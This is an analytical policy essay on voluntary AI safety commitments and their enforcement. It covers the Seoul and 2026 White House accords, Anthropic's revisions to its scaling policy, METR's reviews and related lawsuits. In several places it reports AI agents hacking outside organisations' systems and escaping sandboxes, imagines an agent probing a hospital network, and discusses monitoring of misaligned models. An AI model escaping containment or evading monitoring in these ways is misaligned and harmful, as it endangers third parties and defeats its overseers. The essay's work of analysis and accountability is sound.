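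xAI released only a draft, promised to finish it within three months, and took six. Even counting that draft, the evaluation group METR found published policies from 12 companies in the spring of 2025. The other eight signatories, including Mistral and Zhipu, had missed the deadline, and the commitments attached no consequence to this.

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, assessed all 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The frameworks scored between 8 and 35 percent. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored only 52 percent.

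These criteria are more demanding than the Seoul text, so a score of 35 percent doesn't mean that a company broke 65 percent of its promises. But one common weakness concerns the central promise. Companies generally failed to specify the point at which they would pause development, and without such a point it is almost impossible to show that a company should have stopped.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 and published the model's first safety document about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google had called the early version experimental, but anyone could use it, so it was deployed in the ordinary sense of the word. The commitments require an assessment before deployment and public transparency in general, but they don't define "deployment" or set a date for publishing a report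 on each model. The delay was therefore weak evidence of a breach, and nobody had the job of deciding whether one had occurred.

### The text of the 2026 accord

By September 2026 several developers had disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and some of their chief executives were calling for slower development. On 29 September Trump met technology leaders at the White House, and six companies signed what he calls the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is his administration's new name for AI.

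The document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and has one page of text and a second page for signatures. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a news agency report that quotes much of the text, names six company leaders who signed alongside Trump: Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and xAI's Elon Musk. Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined both earlier rounds, did not sign.

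Companies that train and deploy frontier models commit to "four layers of controls and audits":

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. It also makes sure that models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal team.** The team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that somebody fixes any problems. The company must give it the power to do this.
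3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** The auditor independently assesses whether the same controls work.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

Suppose an agent escapes a test environment on a Friday night and starts probing a hospital's network. The controls should detect it and shut it down. If they take until Monday, the internal team should find out why and demand a repair. Months later, the auditor might notice that the repair was incomplete and tell the board committee, which should insist that managers finish it.

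This is a reasonable way to organise a company, and it resembles the arrangement in the EU's Code of Practice, which Meta had refused to sign. But signatories to the Code also report to the AI Office, while the accord's four layers report to the company's own board.

The word "empower" in the second layer may matter most. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, OpenAI lacked people whom managers had to obey more than it lacked people to do the checking. The accord doesn't specify what power the team should have, which could be the authority to halt a test or only the right to raise concerns in writing.

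The accord also contains no promise to stop like the one made in Seoul. None of its four layers requires a company to end a training run or withhold a model, whatever the auditor finds. The companies promise to fix problems, but each decides what counts as a problem and how quickly to act.

### The December deadlines

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December 2026, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. The White House published them that evening, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

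| What each company will do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Announce a plan and schedule for technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene a committee of independent directors to review whether it is complying | End of January 2027 |

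The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) adds that the companies must draft roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity by the end of December. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) points out that nobody has defined the "critical areas" that the controls are meant to cover, and that the White House described the whole list as things the companies "will aim" to do.

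Oddly, a company must hire its auditor a month before it needs to have the standards that the auditor would presumably check. The company writes those standards itself, and there is no deadline for finishing the audit. Illinois will at least require companies to publish a summary of each audit, but none of the accord's four layers requires the auditor's findings to be made public.

The dates are still an improvement. From 1 January 2027, a journalist can ask each company to name its auditor, and a company that can't will have broken a specific promise. Hardly any of the 2023 promises were that easy to test. But the Seoul deadline was just as clear, and eight signatories missed it without any formal penalty.

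### Who would enforce it

The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", names no enforcer and no penalty. In October, his task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). The force has no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026), so it has no legal power of its own to carry out that warning.

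The administration does have other powers. In June, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, which may persuade companies to take the accord more seriously than its wording would. But no official has linked export controls to the accord, so a company can't know whether a late audit would lead to a phone call or a ban. The government could also punish a company it disliked and ignore the same failure at another.

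Two of the officials in charge also work for large potential customers. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic over Claude, is one of his deputies. Anthropic signed the accord four days after an appeals court upheld its exclusion from Pentagon systems.

The task force and the companies will now communicate through the Frontier Model Forum, according to Faisal. This could help companies learn from each other's incidents, but it would make an industry body the channel for information about its own members. Wang and colleagues did not list Nvidia or xAI among the forum's members.

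The Federal Trade Commission was available as a more conventional enforcer. It acts against companies that mislead the public, which might include a company that advertised an audit it never had. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Trump instead named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with harmful uses of AI. State attorneys general could still try to bring cases over misleading claims, since California's suit against OpenAI relies partly on what the company had said about its safeguards.

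### The case for the accord and against it

Trump defended self-policing to reporters on the practical ground that the models are very complex and hard for an outsider to "get into." He is partly right, since company staff usually know a model best. But the accord requires an external auditor, which presupposes that outsiders can do useful work. METR also learned a good deal about the Hugging Face attack from outside OpenAI, even with restrictions on what it could examine.

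Wang and colleagues give better reasons for voluntary measures in general. Companies can try different methods, pursue goals other than avoiding lawsuits, and use the same approach in several countries. These advantages are real when nobody yet knows the best way to contain an AI agent. A law passed in September 2026 might have locked in a poor method.

Londono, of the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation but considers other questions about frontier AI unanswered (Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). The signatories were fairly modest about it. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called it "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, was more satisfied and said the companies were "accepting responsibility"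 for safety.

According to the accord, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation and that Congress is at an impasse. If no laws or regulations follow, the vagueness of the promises matters much more than it would in a first draft of a law.

Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, rejected the approach altogether. He told NPR that the only way to reduce the harm from AI is through legal liability, regulation and a change in the developers' race, whose costs the public bears. "Only" is too strong, because a competent internal team could prevent some accidents without any law. His point about costs is harder to answer, because under the accord a developer that spends an extra month on containment still pays for all of it, while much of the benefit goes to other organisations that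 its agents would otherwise have attacked.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, with the law firm Gerstein Harrow, has brought a class action against OpenAI under California's computer-crime law over the Hugging Face attack. Duball writes that the plaintiffs reject the idea that the agents' autonomy is a defence. If they win, the threat of liability would probably give companies a stronger reason to maintain the accord's first layer than the accord itself does.

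### Internal use, foreign developers and armed forces

If the invented Fresno laboratory had signed all three sets of promises, the 2023 commitments would mainly have required it to guard the weights during the nine months when only its engineers used the large model, because the testing was supposed to happen before public release. Companies published less evidence about weight security than about any other promise.

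The Seoul commitments would have applied earlier, since they cover development. The laboratory would have had to assess severe risks during the model's life and stop if it couldn't contain them. The accord is the most explicit about this period. Its controls apply during training, and its promise about models accessing systems in unintended ways covers an escape from an internal test. It doesn't name internal deployment, so the laboratory could still dispute whether engineers using the model to write code counts as "deployment".

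The smaller model, which the laboratory gave away, would fall outside the 2023 scope clause if it was weaker than the laboratory's best model at the time of signing. It might also fall outside the other two rounds, which cover only frontier models.

All three rounds leave out important foreign developers. The 2023 signatories were American except for Cohere (Canadian) and Stability AI (British). All six signatories of the accord are American. Only the Seoul commitments included a Chinese developer, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot did not sign them. Where a foreign company did sign, neither its home government nor the governments of countries where people use its models gained any new power over it.

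None of the rounds limits sales to armed forces or how armed forces use a model. Palantir and Scale AI were already military suppliers when they signed in 2023. The national-security risks that companies promised to test for were dangers from the technology, not uses by their own government. If Seoul-style testing showed that a model was too unreliable to choose targets, none of these promises would require its developer to tell a defence ministry or refuse the sale.

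### How the design changed

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Mostly public release | Development and deployment of a frontier model | Training and deployment of a frontier model |
| Signatories | 16 companies | 20 companies | 6 companies |
| Main demand | Test, protect and report on new models | Publish thresholds and stop if risks exceed them | Set up controls and people to check them |
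| Who checks | Nobody | The company, with outside input "as appropriate" | An internal team, a hired auditor and a board committee |
| Penalty in the text | None | None | None |
| Main gap in coverage | Models no stronger than those already in existence | Models behind the frontier | "Frontier model" has no stated definition |

Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, suit the companies that sign them, and let the public verify them. The accord suits its signatories fairly well because it concerns companies that train and deploy frontier models, although Nvidia's main business is selling chips. The 2023 list, by contrast, asked software firms with few models of their own to protect model weights.

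The accord is clearer than the earlier promises about who inside a company should do what, and it has included deadlines since December. But it is vaguer than the Seoul commitments about which risks are unacceptable. A company could therefore appoint the team, hire the auditor and convene the committee on time without deciding what would make a model too dangerous to train.

Public verification has arguably become weaker. The companies that made the Seoul commitments had to publish their frameworks, so Stelling and colleagues could compare them and notice that thresholds for a pause were missing. The accord adds a professional checker who can see things that outsiders can't, but the public has to trust that the checker was strict.

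The two designs would work better together. The accord doesn't specify what standards the controls must meet, so a company could tell its auditor to use the thresholds in its published framework. The auditor, an outsider with access to internal evidence, would then check whether the company had kept its promise to stop. The six companies have until 31 January 2027 to write their minimum standards. They may include that promise, but the accord doesn't require it.

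## Whether voluntary commitments constrain companies or record what they already do

All six companies that signed the White House accord had already published safety frameworks, so it is fair to ask what signing changed. Sceptics ask the same about voluntary commitments in general. Their argument has four premises:

1. Companies mostly promise what they already do.
2. When they promise more, they word it so loosely that hardly any action would break it.
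3. Breaking a promise costs them little.
4. If keeping a promise becomes expensive, they rewrite it.

A promise that fits any one of these descriptions probably won't change what a company does. To constrain a company, a promise has to require something new, in words definite enough that the company could clearly break it, and the company has to lose less by keeping it than by breaking or rewriting it. Few promises meet all three conditions, though some may have done so. The companies' safety frameworks are the best place to look for such promises, because the companies have publicly revised these frameworks several times.

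### A model of when a promise binds

Suppose keeping a promise costs a company *C* more than acting as it would have without the promise. Breaking the promise has an expected cost of *B*, and openly rewriting it costs *R*.

- If *C* is zero, the promise only records what the company was going to do.
- If *C* is above zero but below both *B* and *R*, the company keeps the promise and behaves differently because of it.
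- If *C* is above *B* or *R*, the company breaks or rewrites the promise, whichever is cheaper.

A company's expected loss from a breach is *B* = *pF* + *L*, where *p* is the chance of a fine, *F* is the size of the fine, and *L* is everything else the company expects to lose, such as customers and staff.

Suppose a company promises four weeks of outside testing before each release, but would have tested for one week anyway. If its new model will earn $100 million in profit a week, the three extra weeks of testing cost the company $300 million. A promise of only one week would have cost nothing, because it would not have changed what the company did.

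A $1 million state penalty wouldn't persuade the company to wait, even if it were certain to be fined, because it earns that much in under two hours. A court would have to find 300 separate violations at that rate for the total fine to equal the cost of testing.

The EU's maximum fine of 3 percent of turnover would be $1.5 billion. Considering only the fine, the company should wait if it puts the chance of paying the maximum above 20 percent. If it puts the chance at 5 percent, the expected fine is $75 million, and it would need to expect at least $225 million in other losses to justify waiting. A fine of a tenth of the maximum would be too small to justify waiting even if it were certain. The AI Office could also take the model off the European market. If Europe supplied a fifth of the profit, a 15-week ban alone would cost $300 million.

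The fine in the EU figures is for breaking the AI Act, so it counts only if the Act would also have required the promised testing. The model also treats the delayed profit as lost for good, although some customers would just buy later.

In this model, a heavy fine for breaking a promise achieves nothing if rewriting the promise costs little. If the public justification that SB 53 requires for a rewrite brought $5 million worth of bad publicity, the invented company would still rewrite its promise and release its AI model three weeks early. The model also implies that promises change companies' behavior least where companies care most about safety, since those companies would have run most of the tests anyway.

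The premise that companies lose little by breaking commitments is therefore about right for state penalties, but it could be wrong about *L*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), Anthropic's chief executive describes one way that reputation works. He asks new recruits who came because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that those companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice. He gives no figures and has a stake in the story, but skilled researchers are scarce enough to make it plausible.

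Anthropic's experience suggests that this pressure has limits. The company dropped its best-known safety promise in February 2026. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that by September it was preparing to sell shares to the public and had two profitable quarters in a row. Any loss of trust from the change didn't stop the company from taking the lead.

### Acts that cost something

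Companies sometimes promise more than they already do, and the clearest example is Anthropic's commitment to safeguards against biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic made the commitment in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, for future models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. At the time, it had no such model and had not yet built the safeguards. In May 2025 it activated them for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, before it had established that the model needed them.

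These safeguards include classifiers, which are programs that screen questions and answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic's researchers estimated in early 2025 that their classifiers added about 24 percent to the computing needed to run a model. The classifiers also block some harmless requests. So *C* was above zero, and Anthropic accepted it.

Fear of a lawsuit, or of the scandal that would follow an attack, could also explain what Anthropic did. Two months later, OpenAI applied comparable safeguards to one of its products under its own framework. That fits Amodei's account of good practice spreading between companies, but the two companies may also have had the same fears at the same time. Still, Anthropic's framework required its staff to start preparing long before the model existed, and fear of a scandal tends to come later than that.

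According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 11 months in a channel used by contractors, affecting 133 million exchanges. Anthropic disclosed this itself in August 2026 and revised its February assessment of the risk for the worse. Its policy requires it to report deviations from the practices it has described. Anthropic met that reporting commitment, though late, after failing to keep its commitment to have safeguards for almost a year.

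Anthropic's delay of its Mythos model is weaker evidence than it looks that voluntary commitments constrain companies. In October 2026, Nathan Calvin of Encode listed nine things Anthropic had done that seemed at odds with its warnings. Amodei answered with a list of commercially costly acts, including the Mythos delay, the biological safeguards, the dispute with the Defense Department and support for SB 53. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic delayed Mythos over hacking, but none of the four capability thresholds in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers hacking, and the policy's changelog doesn't mention removing one since February. Anthropic gave up revenue by holding the model back, but its framework doesn't seem to have required it to.

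Anthropic had other reasons to delay. A limited release gave defenders time to repair their software, and it may have helped Anthropic's standing with officials who worried about the model. Amodei acknowledges that someone could suggest an ulterior motive for each item on his list. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, doesn't think any of them was a scheme, but believes other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to act as it did in several cases.

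A company's motive is a slightly different question from whether its promise binds it. If Anthropic delayed Mythos purely out of concern for hospitals and power stations, it deserves credit, but the framework did not cause the delay.

Calvin's list includes deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy internal spending to speed up AI research. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and came before his September call for a slower pace. Both lists can be accurate, because a company can pay for expensive safeguards on each model while building the next one as fast as it can.

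Better evidence would be a case in which executives wanted to release a model, their framework forbade it and they waited. No company has clearly documented one. That doesn't prove much, because a framework that works well might prevent such clashes by getting staff to have the safeguards ready by the time they are needed. Anthropic says its earlier policy had this effect, calling it a "forcing function".

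### What the wording rules out

OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project over GPT-5.3-Codex showed how hard it is to prove a breach once a company says its own wording is ambiguous. The frameworks contain many vague phrases, but some parts are more precise than others.

Anthropic's current policy sets specific procedural requirements. The company must publish a Risk Report every three to six months and show the unredacted version to at least 200 employees. If it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any model it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. An outsider or an employee could tell whether Anthropic had done these things.

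The policy is much less definite about what level of risk is too high. A developer should make a "strong argument" that its models won't cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the company's argument is good enough. If a major reason for their decision is low marginal risk, meaning that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other developers' models, the board and a separate trust must also approve.

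Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy had more numerical requirements. The 2023 version required staff to use 1 percent of a model's training computation when trying to bring out its dangerous abilities, and to leave a sixfold safety buffer. Anthropic removed both requirements in October 2024, explaining that specific methods go out of date and that the science of testing wasn't mature enough to set a precise buffer.

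That explanation is reasonable. In the same revision, Anthropic changed its rule for models that can copy themselves and survive without human help. This ability would previously have triggered stricter safeguards, but the company had come to think that, at the level it first considered, the ability didn't justify them. A precise rule written in 2023 could easily have been wrong. But a company looking for an excuse would use the same wording as one with a good reason to be vague.

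### How Anthropic revised its promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the strictest promise in its policy. The original text, quoted by PC Gamer, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy specified the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable at each level of capability.

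Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The stricter safeguards are mostly in the industry list, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments".

Anthropic still promises to delay development or deployment in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or one that had helped to double the rate of AI progress. (Doubling is a demanding standard here. If effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, Anthropic would need to see growth of about 81-fold, which is two years' progress in one.)

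- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- **Every competitor is careful.** If all competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk, Anthropic will wait until it matches them.

Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, which is when the pressure to cut corners would be greatest. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but that doesn't commit it to pausing.

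Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops alone, the least careful ones set the pace. According to Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The argument has some force, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when it already had rivals. Anthropic also concedes in the policy that the situation it worries about "has not yet arisen". So it rewrote the promise because it expected that keeping it might become difficult, not because it was about to have to stop. This is close to what the sceptics predict, though it happened earlier than they predict.

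In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz treats the change as a question of trust. Critics say Anthropic's employees had repeatedly described the old policy to them as binding. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the new version from inside the company but wasn't there when it made the original commitments, thinks making such specific commitments was a mistake. Even if he is right about the policy, the episode makes Anthropic's next promise less credible, because outsiders now know the company may later decide that promise was a mistake too.

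The changelog is useful for checking whether the policy moved in only one direction.

| Version | What became looser | What became stricter |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full tests after six months of improvements to a model instead of three; fixed testing numbers removed | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; reports on capabilities and safeguards |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | New threshold for helping moderately resourced state weapons programmes |
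| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Nothing |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Unilateral promise to pause removed | Regular Risk Reports and a public roadmap |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Nothing | A trust that helps choose the board can demand outside review and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Faster research through AI doesn't count towards the threshold unless overall progress accelerates | Anthropic must disclose when it redacts a public report |

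Some of these changes look like honest corrections. The timing of version 2.2 raises more doubt, because Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before it released the first model that had to meet it. The company gave two reasons: few employees could steal a model, and the danger in question came mainly from many people getting around the safeguards.

Overall, Anthropic has weakened its promises about what it will refuse to build and strengthened its promises about what it will tell people. The sceptical argument is therefore stronger against promises to stop than against promises to disclose, which are less burdensome to keep and easier to check.

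### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar escape clause. The April 2025 version lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These are real conditions, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

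Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could cause severe harm, and sets out recommended levels of security against theft for them. Google recommends these security levels to the whole industry, and warns in the 2025 version that its own adoption may depend on whether others adopt them too. The company also sets lower alert thresholds to give itself time to prepare. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025, and Google responded by testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards. It did not withdraw the model, and the framework did not require a halt at that point.

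A promise to publish is much less useful without a deadline. In the three weeks before Google published that model's safety document, people could read in the framework what Google would test for, but they had no results to help them decide whether to trust the model.

All three companies have therefore tied some of their strictest safeguards to what their rivals do. If one careless developer releases a dangerous model, the others can cite that release as a reason to relax their own safeguards. A company's *C* depends on its competitors, because an extra month of testing costs far more when a rival is ready to take its customers.

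This is hard to reconcile with the same companies' promise in Seoul to stop, which did not depend on what rivals did. The companies could answer that the Seoul text lets each of them choose and revise its own thresholds, in which case the promise ruled out less than it appeared to.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

A company can misjudge its own compliance in good faith, so outside review matters even if one trusts the company. Anthropic's policy requires a full external review when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and is so heavily redacted that readers couldn't judge its conclusions. The trust that helps choose Anthropic's board can also demand a review of all or part of any report. METR has reviewed parts of both reports Anthropic has published so far.

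METR (2026) reviewed the claim in Anthropic's February 2026 report that the risk of catastrophe from models automating research was very low. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of its own staff, which METR thought had too few respondents and overly coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR found the report's evidence inadequate, but agreed that the risk was very low based on evidence that emerged later, including its own tests. Anthropic was then expected to revise the public text, so the review would change at least what the company published.

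Anthropic published its second risk report in August 2026. In the 186-page report, the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (models that pursue goals their developer didn't intend) from "very low" to "low", as the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had been low in July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public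 version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This agreement is worrying because a low rating that depends on the models being weak will stop being accurate as they improve, and the reviewers doubted that the company would notice.

For the October review, METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic did neither, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions. This counts in Anthropic's favour, but a reviewer who knows about a veto may write more cautiously from the start.

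Access then improved a great deal. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that from mid-October six METR staff had company hardware and desks, and could use Anthropic's tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team could. Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's published risk analysis.

METR had more access than before, but readers saw less of the evidence behind its judgment. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. A companion document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that catastrophic risk was low in July but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed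 an early warning threshold.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR also isn't independent in the way an accountant must be, since it acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

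The objection about independence is fair given how the arrangement is structured, but METR's published findings are hardly those of a captured reviewer. The objection about authority is harder to answer. In the model, embedded evaluators raise the chance of discovering a breach but don't change the penalty. If METR concluded that an AI model was too dangerous to use, it could publish its finding, but Anthropic would still decide what to do.

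### Promises that become law

Lawmakers can add a penalty to a promise by copying it into a statute. SB 53 did this with safety frameworks, and it also bound any large developer that had fallen behind the others. xAI, for example, finished its framework late under the Seoul commitments, when lateness had no legal consequence.

Companies can influence which rules become law. Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger SB 53 than the version that passed, and his November essay proposes laws on risk assessment, audits, embedded evaluators and the speed of development. But the draft federal bill Anthropic circulated would have overridden significant parts of state law, which is one of Calvin's complaints. A company that has already paid for a safeguard has a commercial reason to want its rivals to pay for it too, but less reason to want a rule that goes beyond its own practice.

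When a law makes a voluntary commitment mandatory, a company can also write a separate, weaker document to comply with it. Calvin says Anthropic was the first to do this, with a "frontier compliance framework" that is weaker than its Responsible Scaling Policy and has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Anthropic confirms in the policy that it handles legal requirements such as SB 53's in separate documents. Amodei defends the separation as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin's description is right, California can enforce the compliance framework, while the Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk could still apply to claims in either document.

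European law may have preserved more of Anthropic's commitment to pause than the company's own policy did. Anthropic dropped the pause from that policy, but this didn't release it from its promise under the EU's Code of Practice to proceed with a model only if the risks are acceptable by its own criteria, whatever its rivals do.

Courts can also treat a false safety claim as deception, as California asks one to do in its suit against OpenAI. This raises *B* for a company that has made a definite claim about its present conduct, such as "we monitor all internal agents", but has little effect when the company has only stated a hope. Anthropic could miss every goal on its roadmap without deceiving anyone, because it told readers that the goals weren't hard commitments. Liability for deception may therefore make companies more careful about keeping their promises but less willing to make them.

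Investors put some pressure on companies to keep their voluntary commitments. Anthropic filed its registration statement for a share sale in October 2026, and a company that sells shares to the public can face claims over materially false statements. An investor has more money at stake than a subscriber, and so has good reason to sue.

### Slowing down together

Since so many promises depend on rivals, the obvious remedy is for companies to bind themselves at the same time. If every developer tests for four weeks, none loses customers by waiting. On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for something like this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which argues that developers must slow how fast models gain capabilities so that safety work can catch up. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and a co-founder of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

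Six days later, four people who pay for chatbot subscriptions sued all four companies in a federal court in California, seeking to represent subscribers nationwide. The plaintiffs argue that competitors who agree to improve their products more slowly give customers less for their money, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They object only to "collective restraint", not to a company slowing down by itself, according to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Their complaint also cites a July statement in which senior staff at several laboratories acknowledged intense pressure not to slow down alone.

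The plaintiffs have to prove an agreement, and four executives praising an idea in public may not amount to one. None of them announced a shared limit or a timetable. Harm may also be hard to prove. In early November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI twice as quickly as the year before, which weakens the subscribers' claim that Amodei made their product improve more slowly. The report is also embarrassing for Amodei, though two months is a short time to judge him.

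If a court did find an agreement, safety might not excuse it. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its members had to avoid competitive bidding because low bids led to dangerous buildings. The Court held that a group of competitors can't defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful, and that such arguments should be made to Congress. An agreement on a common test for dangerous abilities would be easier to defend than one on how fast to improve, but Amodei wants to change the speed.

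He foresaw the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the companies didn't need to wait for an exemption or for legislation. President Trump has rejected the calls for regulation. The plaintiffs say they don't object to the companies asking for an exemption or legislation, so their objection is to the companies deciding the matter among themselves.

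Karpf agrees with Amodei that the race is dangerous, but asks why the industry should police itself and notes that the company proposing to slow the race is currently winning it. If the leading companies agreed to limit the pace of development, the limit could protect both the public and their market share, and an outsider would struggle to tell which purpose had shaped it.

No court had ruled on the claims by early December 2026, but a suit can discourage cooperation long before then. Company lawyers may now advise against the conversations that would let each developer know what the others are doing, and without that knowledge Anthropic can't tell whether its conditional promises have taken effect. A company can still lawfully pause on its own. A week after the suit, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time because its agents had escaped another sandbox.
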